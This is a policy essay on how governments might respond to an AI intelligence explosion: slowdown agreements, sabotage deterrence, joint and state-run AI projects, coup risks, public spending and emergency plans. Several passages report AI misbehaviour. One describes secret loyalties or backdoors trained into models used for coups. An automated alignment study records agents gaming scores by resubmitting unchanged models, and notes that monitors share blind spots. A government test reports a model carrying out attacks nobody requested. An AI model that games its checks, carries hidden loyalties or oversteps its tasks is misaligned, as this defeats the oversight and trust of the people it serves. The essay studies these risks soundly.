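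Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and data centres and let software advance slowly. A government that started this way could add computing power later, whereas one that began with a huge expansion would have to persuade companies to demolish it. Software progress is also dangerous, because new algorithms leak more easily than chips and may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. Davidson isn't sure which path is safer. But *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes Larsen as saying that expanding makes sense only if secret projects are a serious concern and both the inspections and the threat of destruction are reliable. Nobody has yet shown that they are, which favours starting with Davidson's version.

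The deal is also politically harder for the United States than for China, which is behind and so would gain from it. According to figures Forethought cites, China's share of the world's computing power would grow from 8% to 20% by 2040, while America's would fall from 80% to 35%. The scenario addresses American reluctance by assuming that the United States makes only good decisions.

### Threats of sabotage

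States could also slow each other without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which saw a rival bidding for AI dominance would probably sabotage the attempt. They call the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. A state might begin by spying and secretly damaging training runs, then move to open cyber attacks, and finally strike data centres. If every state expected this, none would try to pull far ahead.

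Deterrence does not require states to trust each other, and a stronger threat can make up for weaker detection. If sabotage leaves a cheater with only 2 points in the payoff table at 10% danger, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 29%, compared with 56% if the other side merely joins the race.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* objects that the stand-off is stable only while states can monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Both are fairly easy when progress depends on training runs that use thousands of chips. They would be harder in a software-driven intelligence explosion, which could take place in existing data centres and look like ordinary business from outside. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let in a rival's spies.

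A spy service that found a rival's project would also have to judge whether it was dangerous. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could give only a wide range for how fast the company was accelerating. Suppose that in a given year there is a one-in-ten chance that a rival has crossed the line, and that a spy service judges correctly nine times out of ten whether it has. Half of the service's alarms would be false, so a state that acted on every alarm would often attack a rival that had not crossed the line.

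The target might then retaliate, and the most likely participants have nuclear weapons. MIRI's researchers rate the risk of war in such a world as high, compared with medium if governments leave AI companies largely alone, but they rate the risks of loss of control and misuse as lower. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states reduce the danger by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities. Chan and colleagues also want states to make clear whether and how they would deter a rival from scaling up automated research. A clear threat reduces the chance of a misunderstanding, but the rival also learns how far it can go before anyone reacts.

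Even successful sabotage may delay a project only briefly. A developer can restart a damaged project from a saved copy in another building, and will guard it better the second time. Deterrence therefore seems most useful as support for an agreement. Inspectors would supply the evidence that spies lack, and the threat of sabotage would give states some reason to comply.

### A joint project

States could build advanced AI together and share it, instead of limiting separate projects. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought propose Intelsat as a precedent. This international organisation built and owned the first global communications satellite system. They consider it a closer match to AI than the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because satellites, like AI, were valuable to businesses as well as governments.

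Eleven countries founded Intelsat, a satellite communications organisation, in 1964. The United States led in the technology and could have gone ahead alone, but it took about 61% of the organisation through an American company, Comsat, which also managed the system. Each member's votes depended on how much it had invested. The allies accepted American control at first because they got a share of the system and a promise to renegotiate. The network covered the world by 1969, and new terms in 1973 limited any one member to 40% of the votes.

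A joint AI project could start with the United States and its allies. The United States would hold most of the votes, and its allies would supply money, electricity and chip-making equipment in return for access and a share of the profits. The members would stop competing with one another, so they could slow development without fearing that an ally would overtake them.

Sharing also changes rivals' incentives. If the winner of a race had to share enough that it got 8 points instead of 10 and the loser got 4 instead of 2, racing alone at 10% danger would bring 7.2 points, barely more than the 7 from slowing down. The chance of detection needed to deter cheating would drop from 56% to 11%. However, a state that broke an agreement to slow down might also break a promise to share, so the other members would want a guarantee they controlled, such as data centres on their own soil.

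Intelsat is a weaker precedent for cooperation with China. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971. Two satellite systems could coexist, but two AI blocs would still be racing each other, with more resources on each side. The American lead in satellites also lasted for years, which gave the allies time to bargain. In AI, China is perhaps six to 12 months behind and open models perhaps four months, so a joint project that took two years to negotiate might begin after the lead it was meant to share had gone.

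## Government-run AI development and checks on power

An international project could take years to negotiate, but a government can take part in AI development at home much sooner. It could just buy AI systems and attach conditions to the purchase, or it could nationalise the leading companies and run them itself. More government control could end the race between domestic companies, but it could also give a few officials an AI workforce that never refuses an order.

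### Six forms of involvement

A government can combine the forms in the table, for example by writing security requirements into a contract. The effects listed there are judgements, because no government has yet run a frontier developer.

| Form | Speed | Security | Safety effort | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and purchasing | Faster if they bring new money | Better if the contract demands it | Depends on what the contract pays for | Company executives, sharing power with officials if the contract says so |
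| Security requirements | Slower at first | Better | Less outside testing if access rules are too strict | The same executives, with fewer staff who can see the work |
| Emergency production orders | Faster for whatever the government wants | Little change | Worse if the order sets a tight deadline | The president and a few officials, over the executives' objections |
| Partial ownership | Little direct effect, but the state profits from growth | Little change | Better only if the stake carries a veto and officials use it | Executives, plus whoever holds the veto |
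| National laboratory | Slower until it has enough chips and staff | Better against thieves | Free of commercial pressure, but harder for outsiders to check | The head of one agency and the president |
| Merger of leading companies | Faster or slower, as its leaders choose | One place to guard, but one theft could take everything | More time for safety, but no competitor to expose mistakes | One leadership in place of several |

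A contract can give a government a great deal of control. If officials decide when training starts and stops, and the government gets its own copy of the finished model, the company is in effect building the government's AI. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, which reports on a 2025 forecasting workshop, lists reasons a company might agree. The company would get money and perhaps legal protection, and it might fear harsher measures if it refused. A company that worried about safety might also want a say in the project's pace.

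Security requirements protect models from theft and can also help contain them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider making companies run some automated research systems on isolated networks, so that neither a spy nor the AI could get the weights out. But strict clearance rules would reduce the number of people able to notice a problem, and might exclude evaluators such as those at METR.

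The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of other work, as happened during the COVID-19 pandemic. In an intelligence explosion, a president might use this power to give safety testing or cyber defence priority access to computing power. The law might also let a president push a company to develop AI faster than its own staff thought wise.

American policy has moved furthest on ownership. The federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* puts total spending at around $30 billion and reports that analysts consider the legal authority for many of the deals untested. Trump told TIME that he would not nationalise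 frontier developers but might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*.

Trump's likely model is the government's stake in Intel, the chipmaker. The government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the company and got no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. But a government can have influence without a seat. Days before he announced the deal, Trump called for Intel's chief executive to resign.

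A stake also gives the government a financial reason not to slow AI down. Altman has suggested that each leading AI company give American public funds 5% of its equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026). At the $1.4 trillion valuation that OpenAI is seeking, its 5% would be worth $70 billion. If a pause reduced the company's value by a fifth, the government would lose $14 billion. Equal stakes in every company would at least give officials less reason to favour one of them. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim lists a "golden share" among current proposals. It would let the government veto decisions that threaten public safety and needn't pay any dividend, so it would avoid most of the conflict.

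A national laboratory would start far behind industry, and four of the workshop's 11 participants pointed out that government laboratories lack the chips and especially the talent to catch up. A government could ban private work on the most advanced AI and then hire the people who had been doing it, or it could nationalise a company outright. In either case many employees might refuse to stay, although this would matter less if AI did more of the research.

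A merger would pool the companies' chips, so a project formed from three equal companies would have three times the research compute of each. In the standard model, it would then progress three times as fast as each company had if λ is 1, or 1.7 times as fast if λ is 0.5. It could also choose to go slower than any of them, because no domestic competitor would be close to overtaking it.

### The forecasting workshop

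Predictions about a government takeover of AI development vary widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. In 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI" at 13%. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used a more structured method, bringing together six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy for three hours online. They made individual forecasts, read one another's reasons, looked at historical data, discussed their disagreements and then forecast again, without having to reach a consensus.

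For the main question, participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system to make leading teams' research on algorithms ten times as fast. They assumed that someone would develop this system in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led if the government both decided when to start and stop development and acquired the final model. The average answer was 34%. This isn't the overall chance that the government takes over AI development by 2035, because the system might come later or from another country.

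The interval of 11% to 61% shows how unsure a typical participant was, not how much participants disagreed with one another. Each participant gave a range that they were 90% sure would contain the answer of an ideal forecaster with all available information. The published interval runs from the average lower end of these ranges to the average upper end. Participants did disagree, with policy experts averaging 40% and forecasters 28%.

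The 34% divides into five kinds of project:

| Kind of project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Government coordinates several laboratories | 14% |
| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds it from start to finish | 4% |
| Government nationalises a company partway through | 4% |
| Government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

Trump's refusal to nationalise frontier developers reduces the 34-point total only slightly while he is in office, because voluntary contracts and coordinated projects account for 23 of those points.

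Participants also estimated who would control such a project, assuming that a government-led project had already built the system. They gave a 46% chance to the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency, and a 54% chance to a civilian body such as the Department of Energy. Multiplying 46% by 34% gives roughly a 16% chance of a military or intelligence project, assuming the system appears in the United States by 2035.

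The historical data covered 35 American innovations in five groups. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects but only 23% of past AI breakthroughs. Weighting all five groups equally gave an estimate of 59%, higher than the participants had forecast. Eight participants raised their forecasts after seeing the data, but most changed them only slightly. They may have been right to give the data little weight, since past AI breakthroughs are arguably the most relevant group, and companies and universities led most of those.

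An average of eleven answers is not very precise. If one person had answered 90% instead of 10%, it would have risen by seven points. The organisers chose the 26 people they invited partly through their own networks. Several of the experts had worked for defence or intelligence agencies, which may have made a government project easier for them to imagine. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* warns that only two studies support the accuracy of such exercises over such long periods.

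The definition also leaves out some likely ways for a government to gain control. Three participants thought the government was more likely to acquire a system after a company had built it, which would not count. A law letting the president halt any training run would not count either, unless the government also got the model. The workshop is therefore better evidence that informed people are very unsure about a government-led project than for any particular number, and it provides little evidence about weaker forms of control.

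### Arguments for and against a central project

Supporters of a central project expect it to improve security, because a government could put its best protection around one project instead of several. One workshop participant also expected private contractors to have weaker cyber security than government laboratories, which is plausible given that Anthropic discovered more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. But a spy who got into a merged project could steal everything the country's best researchers knew.

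Another argument for a central project is that it would end the race between American companies. If only a few months separate the leaders, none of them can pause for long without falling behind. A merged project could use the whole American lead over China for safety work. Whether it would do so depends on why the government created it. Workshop participants thought fear of China was the main possible reason for a government project, and a project founded on that fear would be under pressure to hurry.

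Supporters also appeal to democratic authority. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it can't be left to oligarchs. Private control could become extreme. Antena 3's *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI* reports that Altman told staff in a memo that it would be terrible if one company used AI to eliminate its competitors and control much of the economy. He thought such a company would probably begin by destroying everyone else's AI chips.

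But government control is democratic only if elected representatives can supervise it. Kim's precedent is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company that Congress established after rejecting Henry Ford's bid for a government dam and factories. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute says Trump's recent investments did not go through Congress in this way. The same could be true of an AI project. Workshop participants thought the most likely form was a group of companies under government coordination, and one noted that this might need no public money. A president might therefore be able to set it up without asking Congress to fund it.

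The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that people demand central control whenever a powerful new information technology appears. This is a reason to be suspicious of such demands, but AI might be able to do the work of the officials who control it, which earlier technologies could not.

A national project might also intensify the race abroad. China would probably see an American military project as a threat and respond with a larger project of its own. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* warns that even overconfident predictions of an American project could lead other countries to start theirs. A civilian project open to allies would look less threatening, though a rival might not believe that it would stay civilian.

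Secrecy would make mistakes harder to find. METR can publish its disagreements with Anthropic, and another company can test Anthropic's claims against its own experience. A classified project could hide its failures from both. Staff who objected would also have fewer places to go, because leaving the project would mean leaving frontier research.

### How automated labour weakens checks on power

Even a president with complete legal authority depends on officials and soldiers to carry out orders, and they can refuse, delay, resign or tell a journalist. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence. It describes three ways a small group might use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone at a developer could train a secret loyalty into systems that the government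 and armed forces later adopt. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion and planning.

A central project would make the last two easier. If every agency used models from the same training run, any hidden loyalty would be present in all of them. If no other organisation had a comparable system, nobody could match the project's leaders at detecting or responding to a plot.

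The more people an illegal operation needs, the more likely it is that someone will expose it. Suppose an operation needs 300 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 5%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people have to know, that chance rises to about 90%. Real conspirators choose loyal people and intimidate the rest, so the true chances of secrecy would be higher in both cases, but loyalty is much easier to arrange among ten people than among 300.

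Having many AI systems doesn't by itself restore the lost protection, because a thousand copies of one model will probably all obey a government's order or all refuse it.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) applies this reasoning to the American presidency. Human officials have legal protection if they refuse to break the law, and may face prosecution under a later president if they break it. An AI system has neither incentive to obey the law unless someone builds in an equivalent. AI staff would also leak less, because developers will design government AI to keep secrets. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib because people spoke up.

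AI could also finish an unlawful action before a court had time to stop it. If an agency's systems cancelled the benefits of 100,000 people overnight, a judge could order repayment weeks later, but some of them would already have missed their rent. Another problem is that AI agents could act online without revealing that they worked for the government, so the victim of a hack might never learn whom to sue.

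None of this requires superintelligence. In a conversation published by Executive Functions, Rozenshtein says that the AI of the next three to five years could massively increase a president's control over the executive branch. Thousands of officials now interpret a president's wishes in their own way, whereas an AI system given those wishes could apply them to every case. This could make government both more responsive to voters and more dangerous. O'Keefe and colleagues don't argue against using AI in government.

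Governments also adopt software slowly, so people will probably remain in most offices for some years. Soldiers and police would be harder to replace than clerks, because replacing them takes machines as well as software. But an intelligence explosion could speed up their replacement, and a small elite unit of AI systems might be enough for some purposes even if most of the bureaucracy stayed human.

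Small groups could be a danger as well as presidents. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a forum post about Anthropic's Mythos model, argues that other companies' models and eventually open models will match its hacking ability. A small group could then disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment without a large organisation or much expertise. This is weaker evidence for coups than for sabotage, because disrupting a government is easier than replacing it. But it does mean that spreading AI widely, which limits the power of a central project, also creates a risk.

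### Safeguards and how far anyone has tried them

One proposal is to make AI refuse illegal orders, as people can. *Law-following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) sets out a research programme for AI agents that obey human laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also proposes drawing on legal principles and methods, which matter when a rule is unclear. Both are research proposals, and *Law-following AI* is presented as only a first step.

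The hard part is deciding who interprets the law. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders an AI system to freeze an opposition party's bank accounts. If the system accepts the legal opinion of the president's own lawyers, a biased opinion is enough to get round the safeguard. If it relies on its own reading, the company that trained it may gain a veto over an elected government. A system could instead refuse clear violations and wait for a court in doubtful cases, though this would cause some delay in real emergencies. Someone would also have to check that no hidden instruction switches off this behaviour. O'Keefe and colleagues list such backdoors among the problems still to solve.

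Having several independent suppliers is the safeguard closest to existing practice, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others already compete. Merging them would remove it. But competition protects against unlawful orders only if the government needs more than one supplier's cooperation. Suppose each company's AI has a 10% chance of carrying out a particular illegal order. If a president can choose among three companies, the chance that at least one system will comply rises to about 27%, whereas if all three have to approve the action, the chance falls to 0.1%. These figures assume the systems fail independently, which is doubtful if the companies use similar training methods. A government could still require one company's AI to check important actions by another's.

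Legislatures and courts could get better information about what government AI does. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether developers could design systems that report abuses to Congress, send regular updates to its committees, or automatically obey subpoenas and court orders. A judge can issue an order only after hearing about a problem, so automatic obedience would work best with automatic reporting and a short wait before any large, irreversible action.

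Chan and colleagues suggest buying AI tools to strengthen the checks between branches, and giving citizens timely access to systems that help them detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. According to Oxford Political Review's *The Rule of Law in the Age of AI* (2026), courts have begun to use ordinary AI tools, which often speed up decisions. But Senator Chuck Grassley has called on every judge to adopt formal measures against misuse. Using AI to draft a ruling is also very different from using it to investigate an executive branch that has better models and more computing power.

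Published rules have the longest track record. The White House budget office finalised guidance on agencies' use of AI in March 2024, and a law requires agencies to list their AI uses (Center for American Progress, 2024). Congress could learn from such a list that an agency uses AI to screen visa applications, for example, but not whether the system would refuse an illegal instruction. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave, and Chan and colleagues want governments to share similar information about their own systems. Outsiders would then need a way to confirm that an agency was running the model it had described, especially if the work was secret.

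Congress could make several of these ideas conditions for government purchases of AI. For instance, it could refuse to fund systems that lacked secure logs or could not obey a court order. This would avoid the dispute over licensing, because a company that disliked the conditions could decline to sell. It is still legally unclear how far Congress can use purchasing rules to limit a president's use of AI. Purchasing rules would also do little about a system the government built for itself, unless Congress attached the same conditions to the project's budget.

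Leaders could also abuse safeguards against coups. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong imagines politicians putting their allies in charge of AI companies while claiming to prevent a takeover. Congress could make this harder by letting each party choose some of the supervisors, who would serve fixed terms, but a president who could dismiss them at will would still have power over them.

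## Public spending and emergency preparation

A government can also shape an intelligence explosion by paying for work that companies neglect, without restricting or owning any company. A grant for detecting new viruses doesn't stop anyone from training a model, so it meets less resistance than a pause or a licensing requirement. But the work has to be finished before the danger arrives, and an intelligence explosion would leave less time for it. Governments therefore need plans for emergencies that happen before the defences are ready.

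### Why markets neglect some of the work

A company that detects an epidemic early protects millions of people who never pay it. Markets usually supply too little of this kind of benefit, which economists call a public good. The Institute for Progress applies the argument to AI. The same advance might help people design viruses or detect them, and companies have no particular reason to deliver the detection tools first. In 2025 the institute estimated that technical research on AI misuse and misalignment made up about 2% of published AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year.

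In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) give a different economic reason for influencing the direction of technology, which is its effect on workers' incomes. In an earlier version (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021), they argue that a government that can redistribute income freely should choose the most productive technology and share out the proceeds, while one that can't may do better with a less productive technology that pays poorer people more.

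Suppose one technology gives owners 60 and workers 40, while another gives owners 50 and workers 48. The second produces 2 less in total, but without transfers it is still better if an extra dollar is worth more than 1.25 times as much to a worker as to an owner. With free transfers the first is better, because the government could leave owners with 51 and workers with 49. In the model, the government gets the technology it wants by taxing or subsidising innovations according to who gains from them.

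The case for steering AI is strongest where safety nets work badly. As technology makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering first grow, then decline past a certain point, after which redistribution does more good. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek lists practical measures such as lowering taxes on labour and requiring applicants for public research money to assess the effects on workers.

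This argument applies only partly to safety, where redistribution is a much poorer substitute for steering technology, because a welfare payment can replace a lost wage but can't undo a pandemic. But governments may find it harder to tell which technologies make people safer than which ones raise wages, and they have often backed technologies that failed.

### Grants, computing power, prizes and tax relief

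Chan and colleagues suggest supporting neglected work through tax incentives, compute allocations, prizes and advance market commitments. Ordinary grants are another option. These tools differ mainly in who chooses the project and who loses money if it fails.

Grants pay in advance, so they suit research whose results nobody can specify beforehand. ARIA, a British state research agency, invited applications for cybersecurity work through its programme *Safeguarded AI* (2026), including from "red teams" that attack systems to find their weaknesses. But IFP reports that American researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant. In the worked example with r at 1.5, software would become 32 times as efficient in that time. IFP wants agencies to make more use of fast grants and of flexible contracts that can support whole research organisations.

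A compute allocation gives researchers chips, or time on someone else's. It becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research, because the chips then run the AI researchers as well as the experiments. An automated AI safety researcher of the kind described below costs about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers in the same study. At $4 an hour, $100 million would keep about 2,850 automated researchers working around the clock for a year, not counting the cost of the chips they use to train models.

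With a prize, the government pays only for success and doesn't have to guess who will succeed. IFP's *The Launch Sequence* includes a proposal for a programme of challenges and evaluations to encourage AI development for national priorities. But prize entrants have to finance their own work, which favours rich companies, and someone has to write a test that a useless entry can't pass.

Developers can easily claim tax incentives for safety research, but it is hard to limit the incentives to research that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Suppose a developer would spend $800 million on safety anyway, and a 25% tax credit persuades it to spend $1 billion. The government gives up $250 million in revenue to get $200 million of extra research. The developer also has a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work, and the two are hard to tell apart.

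### An advance market commitment for a vaccine

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at a set price, if it meets a set standard. It suits products such as a vaccine that manufacturers can quickly adapt to a new virus. Such a vaccine would be extremely valuable in a pandemic but nearly impossible to sell beforehand.

Suppose developing a vaccine costs $600 million and has a 30% chance of success, and each dose costs $5 to make. The government promises to pay $35 a dose for the first 100 million doses. A successful company would earn $3 billion above its production costs. With a 30% chance of success, it can expect $900 million on average, so the investment is worthwhile. If the company fails, taxpayers pay nothing.

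The promise can attract several companies at once. If three try, and those that succeed share the order equally, each can expect about $657 million, which still covers the cost of development. A fourth company would stay out, because its entry would lower the expected amount to $570 million, which is not enough to cover that cost. With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%.

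The contract would have to say which viruses the vaccine must work against, how quickly a factory must adapt it, and who runs the tests. It should also be hard to cancel, since a company won't spend $600 million on a promise that the next government can break. A rapid acceleration in AI creates the further risk that a rival will use better AI to design a superior vaccine and take the whole order. If a company puts that risk at one in three, its expected return falls to $600 million, which is no more than it would spend. The government could pay part of the development cost in advance, which would make the commitment more like a grant.

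Evidence on purchase promises is mixed. *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change* (2021) examined trade and patent links between American manufacturing industries. It found that new knowledge stimulated markets and further innovation, but demand did not stimulate either. That favours research grants over purchases, although ordinary demand for manufactured goods is quite different from a guaranteed order for one product. Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme, is more encouraging. IFP says it helped produce a vaccine in nine months, more than ten times as fast as usual. But the programme also simplified regulation and coordinated the whole government, so its success doesn't show what purchase promises would achieve alone.

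### Whether AI can do the safety research

Much of the hope for public spending on safety rests on the idea that AI will speed up safety research enough for it to keep up with an intelligence explosion. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested part of this idea on ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief).

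For each fault, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then shared the result with the other agents and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new method closed. It was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

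For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on a method. On all seven faults the researchers covered, the best AI method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

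The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds because each person submitted an idea and couldn't revise it, while the AI result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The mitigation was also only partial. In two runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

A smaller experiment more closely resembles an intelligence explosion, where each model would help align a stronger successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

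Chen and colleagues detected cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged model to get another chance at a higher score. These agents didn't try hard to avoid detection, and one that did might succeed.

The main limitation is that researchers already had benchmarks for all ten faults, and they can't run the same search on a fault nobody has noticed. Other faults may appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, so each attempt would take much longer than half an hour. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. They also didn't test whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

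*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why the unmeasured part matters. A capabilities researcher can train a model, test it and try again, but an alignment researcher can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster. Somebody has to judge what indirect evidence implies, and people are often bad at this. Training automated researchers on human approval makes the problem worse, because the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice.

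Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose ten tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous model. The chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million if the tests are independent, but one in five if they share the same blind spot. AI researchers built from the same model are likely to share blind spots, and in Chen and colleagues' study the monitor that looked for cheating was the same model as the agents. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that even an honest AI workforce could persuade people that a dangerous successor was safe.

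Automation can greatly speed up part of safety research while safety research as a whole still falls behind capabilities research. Suppose AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast but speeds up only half of safety research by that much. A year's worth of safety work would then take 6.6 months, and in that time capabilities research would make progress that used to take five and a half years. Public money would do the most good in the half that AI doesn't speed up, for instance by paying people to find new faults, turn them into tests and develop ways to check work they can't judge directly.

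### Vaccines and software patches

AI also speeds up some defences against misuse more than others. Suppose a new vaccine takes two months to design and ten months to test, manufacture and deliver. If AI makes the design stage ten times as fast, the vaccine still takes 10.2 months. A software patch might take 15 days to find the flaw, write the repair and test it, then five days to install. If AI makes the first stage ten times as fast, the total falls from 20 days to 6.5.

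Policy can shorten some of the physical steps, as Operation Warp Speed did. Governments can also buy defences that work before anyone has identified the virus. The Launch Sequence includes a plan for metagenomics, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal an unfamiliar virus. IFP also favours far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can kill germs in indoor air. Both take time to install, and governments don't need to wait for better AI to begin. Spending alone probably won't be enough, because IFP doubts that such defences would outpace the worst pandemics. It therefore also wants companies that make custom DNA to screen their orders and customers.

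In cyber security, IFP's "Great Refactor" would use AI to rewrite widely used open-source code so that common memory errors no longer let attackers in. "Operation Patchlight" would give defenders advanced AI to find and repair weaknesses. But a repair protects a power station only after the operator installs it, and IFP expects slow government purchasing to delay such work. Officials could fix the purchasing rules now, before the best repair tools exist.

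IFP published most of these proposals in August 2025. In January 2026 it asked for more, and the new call also covers ways to adapt institutions to advanced AI. IFP helps authors find philanthropic funding and project leaders, so a project can start without a government programme.

### Emergency plans

Because laws can take years to pass, a government has to decide how to respond to an emergency before the agreed warning sign appears. Haste also leads to worse decisions. Robert F. Kennedy, who helped his brother handle the Cuban missile crisis, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course.

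Chan and colleagues recommend plans for mass unemployment, international instability and loss of control. IFP suggests that if an unreleased model shows new skill in making biological weapons, governments could respond by building up protective equipment and monitoring sewage for new viruses. A set of plans might look like this:

| Agreed sign | First action | What has to exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|
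| An unreleased model gives much better help with biological weapons | Build up protective equipment and expand sewage monitoring | A duty on developers to report it; suppliers under contract; working laboratories |
| AI agents operate outside their developer's control | Stop the affected workloads and warn other countries | Legal authority; data centre contacts available at all hours |
| An outside assessor finds that AI progress has doubled in pace again | Require extra safeguards before internal use of new models | An agreed measure; an assessor with access |
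| Unemployment rises sharply in several professions at once | Extend and increase unemployment payments | A payment formula in law; computer systems that can handle the claims |

The more an action costs, the stronger the evidence for it should be. If sewage monitoring costs $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage from a real attack, it is worth starting when the chance of an attack exceeds 1%. A $5 billion response that prevents the same damage is worth starting when the chance exceeds 50%. A plan with several steps lets officials begin with cheap measures while the evidence is weak.

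Officials also need legal power to act within days. A legislature could grant specific emergency powers in advance and have them expire after 30 days unless it votes to extend them. Without the expiry date, a leader could use a false alarm to escape the checks on government use of AI.

All of this requires technical staff who can interpret the warning. A ministry can't recruit a team of specialists and get them security clearances in a week, but it could keep some on permanent staff and others on contract for emergencies. War games, which Chan and colleagues also recommend, would show whether these people knew whom to call and what they were allowed to do.

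AI tools could help officials keep up, for example by summarising incident reports or comparing draft rules. Lizka Vaintrob's *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025) names the problem of governments lagging behind in using AI. A government that had avoided AI might have to adopt it during a crisis, with no time to test it or train staff. Using it early on routine work would reveal errors while they did little harm. Early use could also make a ministry dependent on the company it was supposed to supervise, which is a reason to use more than one supplier.

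### What to do now and what to leave to better AI

Governments can't prepare for everything, and some work will become much easier with better AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest focusing on problems that can't wait for a superintelligent AI that people can trust to help. Some of these problems will arrive before such an AI exists. Others have solutions that will no longer be possible by then, such as an agreement to share power. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that good AI advice is of little use if rules or habits prevent officials from using it.

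Governments can't wait for a trustworthy superintelligence before preparing protective equipment, because a weapon designed with AI could appear well before then. They also can't put off reforming slow institutions, because a parliament can't reform itself in the middle of an acceleration. Mathematical proof that critical software is secure may be able to wait. IFP says that proving this for all critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive today but may suddenly become affordable. A government could leave the proofs to later AI and decide now which systems to check first and how to buy the work.

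The test is harder to apply to the law. MacAskill and Moorhouse want early work on the rights of digital beings and on claims to resources in space. Later AI might draft better rules on both, but somebody would still have to decide who approves them, and by then whoever gained most from the intelligence explosion might be able to make that decision alone.

Early preparation can also target the wrong danger. Amodei (2026) mentions the Collingridge dilemma in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Under this dilemma, people often can't predict a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. This favours preparations useful in many situations, such as skilled staff and quick purchasing, over detailed rules for one predicted crisis.

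### What governments have built

The United Kingdom's government employs technical researchers, such as Bowkis, at its AI Security Institute, where they study alignment and test companies' models. In September 2026, the institute reported on its tests of an unreleased version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that the model carried out an attack nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs. Without such a team, officials would have had to rely on OpenAI for this figure.

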